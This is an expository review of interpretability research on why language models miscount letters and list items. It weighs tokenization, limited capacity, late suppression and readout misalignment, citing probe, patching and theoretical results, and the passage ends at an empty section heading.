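# Why Language Models Fail at Simple Symbolic Tasks: Missing Representations, Insufficient Scale or Internal Interference

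## Simple symbolic errors and the methods used to explain them

Simple symbolic errors are mistakes that large language models make on short tasks with one exact answer, such as counting the letters in a word. The tasks need no outside knowledge, and a person can check the result by eye. Models that write working software or solve hard mathematics problems can still fail at these tasks, and researchers disagree about why.

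Most of the examples come from three counting tasks. In letter counting, the model has to say how often a letter occurs in a word. "Apple" contains two p's, so an answer of 1 is an error. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) tests the counting of identical items by writing "apple" ten times in a row and asking how often it appears. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious et al., 2026) tests the counting of different items by asking how many items a bracketed list contains. For example, the correct answer for [the, quick, brown, fox] is 4.

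These tasks make different demands. Counting letters requires information about what is inside a word, whereas the items in a list are all visible. Ait Hou and colleagues therefore separate list counting from letter counting and from arithmetic such as 37 + 86. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) point out that identical items add another difficulty. Each item adds one to the total, but no item records the total, and a note made halfway through the list cannot show which place it refers to because all the places look the same. They use such lists to measure a model's counting capacity, the longest sequence of identical items that it usually counts exactly. They ask for the count at each length in ascending order and find the length at which exact answers are no longer the majority.

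Most of the evidence about what happens inside a model during a simple symbolic error comes from counting, although models also make mistakes in spelling, single-character edits and addition. Counting suits these experiments because the experimenter knows the correct count for every prompt, can change it by one without altering the rest of the sentence, and can often check the model's answer from a single output token.

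### From a prompt to an answer

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is", which a model should complete with 2. The model first splits this text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words, and the split differs between models. In the Llama and Qwen models that Venkatesh studied, each "apple" in a space-separated list is one token. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that "Colosseum" is four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The network receives only an identifying number for each token, not its letters, so any information it has about the spelling of "apple" must come from training.

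For each token the network looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, the main model in Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, has 36 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The layers do not overwrite these vectors. Each layer adds its output to the running total at each token position, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call that total the residual stream. At any position, then:

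final vector = token's starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

Information that one layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. This matters for the dispute over counting because a network can leave the information in place and still add something larger that favors another answer.

Attention heads move information between positions. At the token "is", a head assigns a weight to every position up to and including its own. It multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a matrix, takes the weighted sum of the results, multiplies that sum by a second matrix and adds the product to the stream at "is". Because a head cannot read later positions and "p" comes before "apple" in the prompt, nothing at the position of "p" can depend on "apple". The model can therefore compute the number of p's in "apple"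 no earlier than the end of that word, and attention heads must then move the count, or the information needed to compute it, to "is".

Between rounds of attention, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks transform the vector at each position separately. At "apple", such a block could add information about the word's spelling. At "is", it could turn information copied from other positions into a number, or push the output towards a common answer regardless of the input.

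The token "is" stands at the answer position, the last token of the prompt, whose final vector determines the first token of the answer. After a normalisation step that rescales this vector, the model multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary (about 152,000 rows in Qwen3-8B). Each row gives one score, called a logit:

logit of token t = (row for t) · (final vector)

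The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. These experiments usually use greedy decoding, in which the model outputs the token with the highest probability. Each run through the network produces one token, so the model has to finish the count in a single run unless it writes out intermediate steps.

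Datta and colleagues attribute the errors to interference inside the model's "computation graph", which is the same machinery drawn as a network of parts. *Query Circuits* (2025) takes attention heads and MLP blocks as the nodes and draws an edge wherever the output of an earlier node feeds into a later one. A later block therefore cannot affect an earlier one within the same run. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) adds the starting vectors and the logits as nodes and gives each node a separate copy at every token position. With these additions, the graph for one standard sentence-completion task has on average about 590,000 edges in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and about 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B. A circuit is the subset of edges that matters for one behaviour, and *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) describes finding that subset as the aim of circuit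 discovery. Interference means that some nodes add vectors that raise the score of "2", and later nodes add vectors that lower it or raise the score of a rival.

### The logit difference

To see interference of this kind, a researcher needs a finer measure than right or wrong. Datta and colleagues take the logit of the correct token and subtract the mean logit of the two highest-scoring wrong tokens. Their prompts have the answers 1, 2 and 3, so for "apple" the rivals are in practice "1" and "3". With invented numbers, the calculation just before and just after the last MLP block might run like this:

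| Point in the network | Logit of "1" | Logit of "2" (correct) | Logit of "3" | Logit difference | Top digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the last MLP block | 14 | 15 | 9 | 15 − (14 + 9)/2 = 3.5 | 2 |
| After the last MLP block | 16 | 14 | 9 | 14 − (16 + 9)/2 = 1.5 | 1 |

The block lowered the score of "2" by one point and raised the score of "1" by two. The logit difference fell by 2, and the answer changed from right to wrong. The difference is still positive because the low score of "3" pulls down the average of the rivals, so a positive value does not guarantee a correct answer. Datta and colleagues also report a probability gap, which is the probability of the token the model outputs minus that of the correct token. If no other token scores high enough to matter, the scores in the second row of the table give "1" a probability of 88% and "2" a probability of 12%, a gap of 76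 percentage points.

The logit difference also doesn't show which answer's score changed. If the block had left "2" at 15 and raised "1" from 14 to 18, the difference would again have dropped from 3.5 to 1.5. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that the measure can move because the score of either the right answer or a wrong one changed, and they advise checking the separate logits. Strictly speaking, the block suppresses the correct answer only if it lowers the score of "2", whereas raising the score of "1" promotes a rival.

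Researchers prefer logits to probabilities for tracing an effect to its source. The residual stream is a sum, so with the normalisation held fixed, each head and each MLP block adds a separate amount to each logit. The effect of that amount on a probability depends on the starting level. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) shows, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, that the choice of measure can even change which part of a prompt appears to matter.

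### Probes, the logit lens, patching and ablation

Nearly all the evidence about models' internal computation comes from four methods. Linear probes and the logit lens examine a model's vectors without changing its computation, so their findings are correlational. Activation patching and ablation change a vector during a run and measure the effect on the answer, so they test causation.

A linear probe is a small model that a researcher trains on the vectors of a large one. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the basic idea as training a classifier to predict some property from a model's representations. For letter counts, the researcher runs many words through the model, saves the vector at a chosen layer and position, and fits a matrix that turns each vector into one score per possible count. The highest score is the probe's prediction. The researcher then tests the probe on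 words that were not in its training data. Other studies fit a regression that outputs a number and grade it by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average.

What a probe's success shows depends heavily on the token position. Success at the last token of "apple" means that the count is available there, and success at "is" means that it is also available where the answer forms. Neither result establishes that later layers use the count, because the researcher adds the probe's matrix, which is not part of the model. Belinkov reviews this and other objections.

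The logit lens, introduced in the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT* by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, applies the model's own unembedding to an intermediate vector, as though the network ended at that layer. It needs no training. At the token "is", it shows for each layer whether "1", "2" or another token would rank highest. The method can work because every layer adds to the residual stream, which tends to keep the meaning of each direction stable across layers.

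That stability has limits. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for some models, and that even where it appears to work, a feature may be represented differently in early and late layers. Lincroft and colleagues add that later layers may depend on information that never appears as a top-ranked token. A probe can recover the count from a vector even when the logit lens does not show the right digit, because the probe can be fitted to any direction in the vector, while the lens uses only the rows of the unembedding.

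Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect. For letter counting the clean prompt could be "The number of p's in apple is" (2) and the corrupted prompt "The number of a's in apple is" (1). The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves its internal vectors, then runs the corrupted prompt for comparison. In a third run, again on the corrupted prompt, the researcher replaces one vector with its saved counterpart from the clean run and lets the rest of the network continue from there. Datta and colleagues score the outcome as

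restoration = (patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)

where all three logit differences treat the clean prompt's answer, "2", as correct. Suppose they are 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. Restoration is then 2/4, or one half. A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and a negative score means that the clean vector moved the model further from "2".

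Copying a vector from the clean run to the corrupted run in this way tests whether it is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying from corrupted to clean tests whether the vector is necessary to keep that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If an answer needs two components jointly, restoring only one doesn't bring it back, but damaging either one spoils it. When either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the answer back, but damaging only one doesn't spoil it.

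Patching results also need careful interpretation because a vector from a late layer already contains the results of earlier layers. A successful patch may show only where the count passes through, and the component that computed it may be in an earlier layer. Patching also traces only the difference between two prompts, so when only the letter changes, it misses parts of the network that treat p's and a's alike.

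Ablation removes a component's output, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many inputs. It is the obvious way to test whether a late component spoils a correct answer, because the right digit should return when that component is removed. But a block that receives zeros or averages may behave in ways it never would in ordinary use, and other components sometimes compensate for the missing one, which makes it look less important than it was. A changed answer is also weaker evidence than a corrected one. If a model outputs 8 for a list of ten items and 6 once a block is removed, the block had a causal effect on the output, but only a change to 10 would suggest that the correct count was already present.

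### Four explanations and what they predict

Datta and colleagues set out three possible explanations for why language models fail at simple symbolic tasks: missing representations, insufficient scale, or interference inside the network. Much of the later debate has been framed the same way. Garcia argues for a fourth explanation, readout misalignment.

If representations are missing, the network never forms the count. The usual explanation for errors in counting letters is tokenization, which replaces a word's spelling with an identifying number. For lists, it is attention, which may track single items less reliably as the list grows. Ait Hou and colleagues infer from such accounts that different models should fail in roughly the same way and that text split into more fragments should be harder to count. Giving the model the letters one by one should help, but adjusting the last layers could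 not, because they would have no correct count to pass on.

A related possibility is a routing failure, in which information at one position or layer does not reach the place where the answer forms. A probe would then decode the count at "apple" but not at "is". Venkatesh argues that a missing representation calls for better training or a different architecture, whereas a routing failure calls for finding the component that intercepts the information.

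According to the scale explanation, a model can count, but its size, especially its number of layers, limits how high. If so, probes should recover the count accurately for short lists and less precisely for lists beyond the model's counting capacity. Larger models should have a higher capacity. Writing out intermediate steps might also raise the limit, since the model makes another pass through the network for each token it writes.

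In the most specific version of the internal interference explanation, called late suppression, the network computes the right answer but components in the last layers lower its score. These components may be enforcing an output prior, a tendency to give a common answer such as "1" whatever the input. If so, a probe should recover the true count even when the model answers incorrectly. The logit lens, if it works for the model in question, should score the right digit above the wrong one in some middle or late layer and below it at the end. Weakening the responsible components should correct the answer. A larger network would not necessarily do better, because it can learn the same tendency.

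Readout misalignment can cause an error even when no component works against the answer. Suppose that going from two p's to three shifts the final vector in a direction *c*. The logit of "3" then changes by the dot product of *c* and the unembedding row for "3", which is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If the angle is close to 90 degrees, the cosine is close to zero and the logit barely moves, however cleanly *c* encodes the count. A probe would succeed, but the logit lens would not show the right digit at any layer, and ablating late blocks would achieve little. Retraining only the unembedding rows for the digits 1 to 9 should help. In Qwen3-8B those rows hold just 9 × 4,096 = 36,864 numbers, so an experimenter can retrain them and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Training earlier components to write the count in a direction that changes the digit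 logits should also help.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A model may have both an imprecise count and a strong output prior, and it may fail on letters for one reason and on lists for another. Each prediction below assumes that only one explanation applies.

| Explanation | Probes | Larger models | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing representation | Fail to recover the count, above all where the model answers wrongly | Help only if they learn the missing spelling or a better way of tracking items | Changes to late layers do not help; supplying the information in the prompt does |
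| Insufficient scale | Succeed for small counts and lose precision beyond the counting capacity | Make fewer errors and count further | Changes to late layers do not extend the range; more layers or more written steps do |
| Late suppression | Succeed even where the answer is wrong | Need not help, and may suppress more strongly | Weakening the responsible late components restores the right answer |
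| Readout misalignment | Succeed, although the logit lens does not show the right digit | Need not help unless training brings the count and the digit rows into line | Ablation does little; retraining the digit rows, or the components that write the count, helps |

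## The case that the letters are missing from the input

A common explanation for letter-counting errors is that the model receives token numbers instead of letters and has to learn each token's spelling from its training data. In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You (2024) call this knowledge, such as how many r's a token contains, "token awareness". They argue that a model with a flawless counting procedure will still give a wrong total if it lacks this knowledge for even one token in the word.

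### One word through a tokenizer

Most large language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (Sato and Sasano, 2026) describes the method as starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text. The tokenizer then uses this list of merges to split new text into tokens. Frequent strings become single tokens, while rarer words break into several.

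According to Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, the tokenizer of GPT-4o splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". Ten letters become three numbers. With invented values, the model might receive 412, 7093 and 15820. Nothing about the number 15820 indicates that "berry" has five letters or that two of them are r's. To give the right answer, the model has to have learned three separate facts and then add them up:

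r's in "st" (0) + r's in "raw" (1) + r's in "berry" (2) = 3

Tokenization also removes the link between a word and its spelled-out form. If a user types "b e r r y", the model receives single-letter tokens whose numbers have no built-in relation to 15820. Token boundaries also vary. Zhang and colleagues give "str" as the first token of "strawberry", which would put one of the r's in a different token, and some tokenizers treat a word differently when a space precedes it.

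The "strawberry" question is no longer a good test. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the most advanced models of November 2025 answered it correctly, and presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on it specifically. The paper also reports that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still made errors on misspelled versions and made-up words. These examples come from a few deliberate attempts to cause errors, so they do not indicate how common the errors were. *CharBench* (2025), a broader benchmark, asks models to count characters and locate them within words. The open and proprietary models it tested averaged 50.3% accuracy.

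### Why ordinary text teaches spelling slowly

People rarely write down which letters a word contains, because any reader can see them. Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, compare spelling to the common-sense facts that nobody bothers to state. They express the idea through mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For the spelling *C* of a word and the text *X* around it,

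I(X; C) = average of log [ p(x, c) / (p(x) · p(c)) ]

The value is zero when the surrounding text reveals nothing about the spelling, and Cosma and colleagues take it to be close to zero in ordinary writing. The formula does not quite support this. If every word has exactly one spelling, text that helps predict a word helps predict its spelling just as much, and language models predict words well. The argument works better as a claim about what a model can learn from. When a model's input consists of identifying numbers, very few sentences connect a number with its letters.

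Cosma and colleagues measured how slowly this learning proceeds by training small models from scratch on 19 text-editing tasks. Seven tasks operate on whole words, such as reversing their order, and twelve operate on characters, such as removing every r. None involves counting. The vocabulary contained single characters and up to about 32,000 random strings of 4, 6 or 8 characters, with each string as one token. The researchers recorded the training step at which accuracy on the character tasks first rose above 0.5%, which marks the start of learning rather than mastery.

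With 8,192 four-character tokens, a standard model of 10 million parameters did not reach that threshold within 750,000 steps. A version with a small added module that lets each token attend to its own characters reached it after 77,000. The standard model needed about 15 times as many parameters to start learning at a similar point, after 81,000 steps. Larger vocabularies and longer tokens delayed the start further, roughly in proportion to the square root of the vocabulary size times the number of characters per token. Developers have nevertheless been moving to larger vocabularies for other reasons.

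Cosma and colleagues expected ordinary text to be harder than random strings, because its words vary in length and use some letters far more than others. They repeated the test with sentences from Wikipedia and the tokenizers of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, and the standard model failed to learn the character tasks. But that model had 10 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than the models in most counting studies, so the result does not show whether a large model would also fail.

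If the training signal is the bottleneck, changing how the training text splits into tokens should help. *StochasTok* tests this by varying the split at random during pretraining, so a model might see "berry" whole in one sentence and as "ber" and "ry" in another. The paper reports that models trained this way learn spelling-level detail in addition to what they learn from standard tokenization. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, instead put spelling information into the token vectors before pretraining. This had no significant effect on how quickly training converged, but convergence measures general language learning and may not reflect performance on spelling tasks.

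### Separating the letters in the prompt

Zhang and colleagues left the models unchanged and made the letters visible in the prompt. They tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024 and long since superseded. The test items were random strings of two letters, such as a and b, in three length ranges with 1,000 strings each, and the models had to count one of the letters. Each string appeared in four formats. Without separators, the tokenizer merges two to four letters into one token. Spaces or commas keep the letters apart, though a letter often shares its token with the separator. Quotation marks and commas together give every letter a token of its own. GPT-4o mini answered either directly or after writing a running count, letter by letter. Its accuracy in counting a's was as follows:

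| Format of the string | 10–20 letters, direct answer | 10–20 letters, running count | 30–40 letters, direct answer | 30–40 letters, running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abba | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| a b b a | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| a, b, b, a | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| "a", "b", "b", "a" | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

The running-count columns strongly support this explanation. On short strings, accuracy more than doubled when each letter had its own token. On long strings without separators, writing a running count gave worse results than answering directly, and all the errors Zhang and colleagues examined in this condition were undercounts. They attribute this to merged tokens such as "abaa", in which the model may fail to register any of the a's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more accurate but followed a similar pattern. With a running count on the longest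 strings, it counted a's correctly in 50.6% of cases without separators and 91.4% with commas.

The direct answers support the explanation less. For strings of 30 to 40 letters, giving each letter its own token raised accuracy only from 6.4% to 7.9%, so seeing the letters was not enough when the model had to produce the total at once. The choice of strings favors the explanation, because a token such as "abaa" is rare in ordinary text and a model has had little chance to learn its spelling. "Berry" is far more common, so tokenization may reduce accuracy less for real words.

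In strings of 80 to 100 letters drawn evenly from z, b, r and e, GPT-4o mini counted z's correctly in 61.6% of cases and e's in 51.9%. Hidden spelling doesn't explain this difference, because every letter was a separate token. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the vectors for common letters carry more unrelated information, which interferes with attention.

A byte-level model would provide a cleaner test than added punctuation. It reads text as a sequence of bytes, one for each ordinary English letter, so it never has to learn how a token is spelled. Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024) could not include such a model in *CUTE*, their benchmark of spelling tasks, because they knew of none with instruction training. Developers have continued to work on byte-level models such as *Bolmo* (2025). A high spelling score from a byte-level model would settle little in the dispute over counting, because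 the model can spell a word by copying its input, but to count letters it must still find the matching ones and add them up. Edman and colleagues also estimate that byte-level input makes sequences about five times longer, and Cosma and colleagues note that models trained on characters or bytes learn more slowly and need more data.

### Spelling knowledge in token embeddings

Models learn a good deal of spelling even though their input lacks letters, which is the direct reply to the missing-letters view. The evidence comes from a probe that Itzhak and Levy trained to generate a token's letters from only its embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. Given the embedding of "cats", for example, the probe has to generate c, a, t and s. Edman and colleagues summarize the result by saying that models learn to spell their tokens "to some extent".

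Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained a probe on a simpler question, whether a token contains a particular letter. For each letter they chose equal numbers of tokens with and without it, so that guessing would be right half the time. They also kept different forms of the same word, such as "walk" and "walked", on the same side of the split between training and test data. On embeddings from GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, the probe reached an F1 score of 93.7, where 100 is perfect. On random vectors it reached 48.4. Recall was 95.2% for a token's first letter and 94.5% for its second, so the result does not come only from alphabetical word lists. It also did not depend on frequent words, since letters were if anything slightly easier to recover from rare tokens.

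Part of this success may come from token length. A ten-letter token is more likely to contain an e than a three-letter token, and a probe can exploit that. Sato and Sasano therefore repeated the test after matching the length distributions of tokens with and without the letter. GPT-J's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.0%, which is still far above chance. They explain the remaining gap to the 2022 result by saying that Kaushal and Mahowald's figures cover only the letter z, but Kaushal and Mahowald describe them as averages over all 26 letters.

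Sato and Sasano also investigated where the information comes from by training nanoGPT, a small GPT-style model. With byte-pair tokens and normal English text, the probe's accuracy was 66.7%. When each whole word was a single token, accuracy was still 61.2%, even though this model had almost nothing from which to learn spelling. The probe must have inferred letters from meaning and grammar. For example, Kaushal and Mahowald note that about 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so an embedding that marks a word as an adverb makes a y likely. When Sato and Sasano replaced each vocabulary item with a random string, which removes such clues, accuracy for whole-word tokens fell to 50.0%. A probe that does somewhat better than chance is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to spell.

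Byte-pair encoding hides the letters inside tokens, but it also leaves clues about them. Suppose the tokenizer's rules give high priority to merging b and c. A token that ends in b will then rarely come directly before one that starts with c, because the tokenizer would usually have joined the two letters. Over many sentences, a model can use such patterns to partly recover the letters in each token. To isolate this effect, Sato and Sasano replaced every letter in the training text at random, which destroyed all words and meanings, and the probe still scored 58.2%.

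### From knowing the letters to counting them

A probe that detects whether a word contains a letter does not show that the model has the information it needs to count that letter. The correct label for "berry" would be the same if it had one r instead of two. Datta and colleagues trained their probes on the count itself and report that early and middle layers already encode it. Without evidence of that kind, someone who holds the missing-letters view could accept every result on embeddings and still argue that the number of r's is absent.

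Models can often spell out a token's letters as well, but this ability also falls short of what counting in a single run requires. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, gave four models of about 7 billion parameters three worked examples and asked them to spell single tokens of at least five letters. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of them correctly, and Amber-6.7B, the weakest model, spelled 58.86%. Probes on the embeddings recovered the first letter with over 80% accuracy in three of the models but grew progressively less accurate on later letters. Information about those later letters became reliably available only in higher layers, and in LLaMA3-8B it increased sharply a little before the middle of the network.

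Hiraoka and Inui took the vectors for this layer-by-layer test from the position just before each letter. When the model predicted the k in "token", its input already included "t o". It therefore needed only one letter per run, and the letters it had already written made the next one easier to predict. To count the r's in "berry" in a single run, a model has to use information about all five letters without writing any of them down, so it can spell well and still be unable to do this.

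The *CUTE* benchmark found a similar gap between spelling and other uses of the letters. Edman and colleagues gave models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 132 billion parameters, four worked examples of each task. The models were very good at writing a word with spaces between its letters. They were much worse at deciding whether a word contained a given letter, although they could usually decide whether a sentence contained a given word. Inserting a letter after every occurrence of another letter was harder still. Command-R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, was 72.8 percentage points less accurate on that task than on the same task with words. The models understood the instructions and could spell the words, but they did not reliably use the spelling in other tasks.

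To study what makes the letters in a word hard to count, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked eight models to count each letter in 10,000 English words. They marked a word as wrong if any of its counts was wrong. GPT-4o, the best model, failed on 17% of the words, and the five open models with the highest error rates failed on more than 60%. If a lack of spelling knowledge caused the errors, rare words and rare tokens should have been harder, because the models had seen them less often. But the rank correlation between errors and word frequency was close to zero for every model, between −0.05 and 0.02. The correlation between errors and the average frequency of a word's tokens was between −0.15 and −0.08, which is in the expected direction but weak.

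The number of tokens in a word correlated modestly with errors, at 0.14 to 0.30. The number of repeated letters correlated much more strongly, at 0.45 to 0.72. Fu and colleagues measured repetition by subtracting the number of different letters in a word from its total number of letters, which gives 4 for "unbelievable" (12 letters, 8 of them different). The models usually gave the right count for letters that appear once and seldom reported letters that were not in the word, but they tended to undercount letters that appear two or three times.

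Some of this correlation is built into the scoring, because longer words contain more letters that could be wrong. They also tend to have more repeated letters. Fu and colleagues avoid this problem by looking only at letters that occur exactly twice and comparing words that have both copies in the same token with words that have them in different tokens. If the main difficulty were adding across tokens, letters in different tokens should have produced more errors. If it were detecting a double letter inside a token, such as the rr in "berry", letters in the same token should have produced more. The error rates were similar, and Fu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is counting itself.

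Fu and colleagues mention another possible explanation for their data. Most letters appear in a word once or not at all, so a model could do well on most of them by checking whether the letter is present and answering 0 or 1. This would undercount repeated letters wherever they appear in the word, and it is compatible with embeddings that record which letters a token contains but not how many of each. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that most errors come from missing information about which letters a word contains, but it cannot show whether the model lacks the counts, fails to add, or tends to answer "1".

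The missing-letters view is weakest at explaining why models miscount the items in a list, since counting them requires no spelling. Ait Hou and colleagues found that lists of random strings were easier for models to count, even though they contain more tokens. An explanation for these errors has to involve the counting process.

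## The case that models lack the capacity to count

To count the items in a list, a model has to combine information from many token positions and keep neighboring totals apart. According to the capacity view, it fails because it has too few layers, too few numbers in its vectors or too little numerical precision. Under the weaker version of this view, a particular model is too small for a particular list, and a larger model would succeed. Under the stronger version, no transformer of fixed size can count lists of every length. (A transformer is the design of alternating attention heads and MLP blocks that nearly all large language models use.) The stronger version can be true without explaining any everyday error, because a model that can't count lists of every length may still have the capacity to count short ones.

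### Depth and precision

Zhang and colleagues argue that counting takes one step per item, because each total depends on the one before. A recurrent network, an older design, reads one token at a time and updates an internal state, so it can add one to a count at every token. A transformer processes all positions in parallel, and each layer can build only on the results of earlier layers. If it added one item per layer, a model with 36 layers, such as Qwen3-8B, could count no further than 36.

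But a transformer doesn't have to count one item at a time, since an attention head can combine ten vectors in the same step as two. Zhang and colleagues also point out that transformers with a fixed number of layers fall into the complexity class TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least a set number of its inputs are 1. It therefore compares a count with a fixed value, so TC⁰ does not rule out counting. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers can even express polynomial conditions on counts, such as whether the number of a's times the number of b's exceeds the number of c's. Zhang and colleagues accept that a transformer with hand-set weights can count, but reply that ordinary training does not find such weights, which is a weaker claim than saying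 the design cannot count.

Precision sets a firmer limit. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that a transformer with fixed depth and a fixed number of bits per stored value cannot count without bound, which confines it to the complexity class AC⁰. If the number of bits grows with the input, the limit rises to the larger class TC⁰. The type of attention also matters. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reports that encoder models with "hard" attention, which uses only the highest-scoring positions, cannot determine which of two symbols is more common. Real models use a fixed number of bits, so the stronger version of the capacity view is correct for a single pass through them. This doesn't explain failures at small counts, because even two bits can distinguish the counts 0 to 3.

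### Three symbols in a plane

A vector can also have too few dimensions for the number of different symbols. Suppose a model represents the letters A, B and C by vectors of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2), C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

These three vectors sum to zero. If the model counts by adding up the vectors of all the letters, a word with two A's, one B and one C gives

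2A + B + C = A + (A + B + C) = A

A word that consists of a single A gives the same vector as a word with two As, one B and one C. Every later layer therefore receives the same input for the counts (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1), and no probe can separate them. With three dimensions, each letter could have its own axis and the two sums would differ.

The example adds vectors, but attention in real models averages them, as *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) notes. The longer word then gives A/4 and the shorter one A. A sequence and the same sequence written twice have the same average, so the average alone can't distinguish them. A model that also has the sequence's length can tell them apart, and in the three-letter example it can recover every count.

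With a fourth letter, different counts can again produce the same average. If the four vectors point north, east, south and west, the two-letter strings north–south and east–west both average to zero. Other arrangements avoid exact collisions because counts are whole numbers, but as the counts grow, some averages get so close together that limited precision becomes a problem.

### Vector size, vocabulary and length

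Yehudai and colleagues formalize this account in theorems. In their main task, the model receives *n* tokens from a vocabulary of *m* symbols and must report how often the last token occurs. Each of the model's vectors has *d* numbers.

If *d* is at least *m*, one layer with one attention head is enough. Each symbol gets its own axis, the head attends equally to all positions, and the result is a histogram from which an MLP block of width *d* reads the right entry. If *m* is at least 2*d*, this method must fail on some inputs. However the vectors are arranged, a result called the Welch bound guarantees that two of them overlap, with a dot product of at least 1/√(2*d* − 1) in size. Take a sequence with *c* copies of one of these symbols and *n* − *c* copies of the other. If the overlap is positive, the model reads the count of the first symbol as at least

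c + (n − c)/√(2d − 1)

The second term is the error. When *n* equals *d* and each symbol fills half the sequence, it comes to about 0.35√*n*.

Another construction counts without a histogram. The last token attends only to copies of itself, so each of *c* copies receives a weight of 1/*c*. A flag in the last token's vector appears in the average at 1/*c* of its strength, and an MLP block converts this value into *c*. The number of dimensions needs to grow only with the logarithm of the vocabulary, but the MLP block must get wider as the sequence gets longer, because neighboring counts produce closer values as they get larger. Counts of 1, 2 and 3 give 1, 0.5 and 0.33, while counts of 30 and 31 give 0.0333 and 0.0323. A standard MLP block approximates the curve 1/*x* with straight pieces, and Yehudai and colleagues prove that the number of pieces must grow in proportion to the sequence length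 *n*.

Their most general theorem covers networks with any number of layers *L*. It assumes that token vectors have length at most *R*, and it limits how much each layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. With *H* heads per layer and bounds *K*₁ on the heads and *K*₂ on the MLP blocks, some sequence of *N* + 1 tokens produces an error of at least

N/2 − (H·K₁·K₂)^L · R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

The proof starts from the fact that *m* token vectors in a *d*-dimensional ball of radius *R* cannot all be far apart, so some pair of tokens, x and y, has vectors within 2*R*/(*m*^(1/*d*) − 1) of each other. One sequence contains *N* copies of x followed by x, and another contains *N* copies of y followed by x. The correct counts of x differ by *N*, but the input vectors are nearly the same. If the network cannot magnify this small difference enough, it must give a wrong count for at least one of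 the sequences.

This error bound rises with vocabulary size and falls with the number of dimensions. Yehudai and colleagues draw the right conclusion about vocabulary but explain it incorrectly, since they write that *m*^(1/*d*) approaches 1 as *m* grows, when it moves away from 1.

A different theorem needs no limit on the weights but applies only to a single layer. The task is to count how often the most frequent token occurs. If no token repeats within either half of a sequence, the answer is 2 when the halves share a token and 1 when they do not. Two people who each hold one half would have to exchange about *n* bits to determine the answer, but *h* attention heads with *p* bits per number can carry only about *d·h·p* bits. The argument does not apply to deeper networks, because they can spread intermediate results over all positions.

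The experiments only partly support the theorems. Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers with 16 to 64 dimensions on vocabularies of 16 to 512 symbols. Errors grew with the vocabulary until the models did no better than guessing the average count. Extra dimensions, layers and heads delayed this but did not prevent it. In the abstract, the researchers claim a strict drop in performance where the vocabulary size *m* passes the dimension *d*, but in the results section they describe a steady decline.

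Yehudai and colleagues also tested four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on lists of up to 30 items and 8 different symbols, with only 10 lists per setting. Errors increased with list length, though much less in Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, which had more code, mathematics or synthetic logic in their training data. The researchers present this as evidence of an architectural limit. But these models' vectors have more than 2,000 numbers, ample room for 8 symbols, so crowding is unlikely to have caused the errors. The differences between models of similar size suggest that the cause lies in training.

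### Dividing the work between attention and MLP blocks

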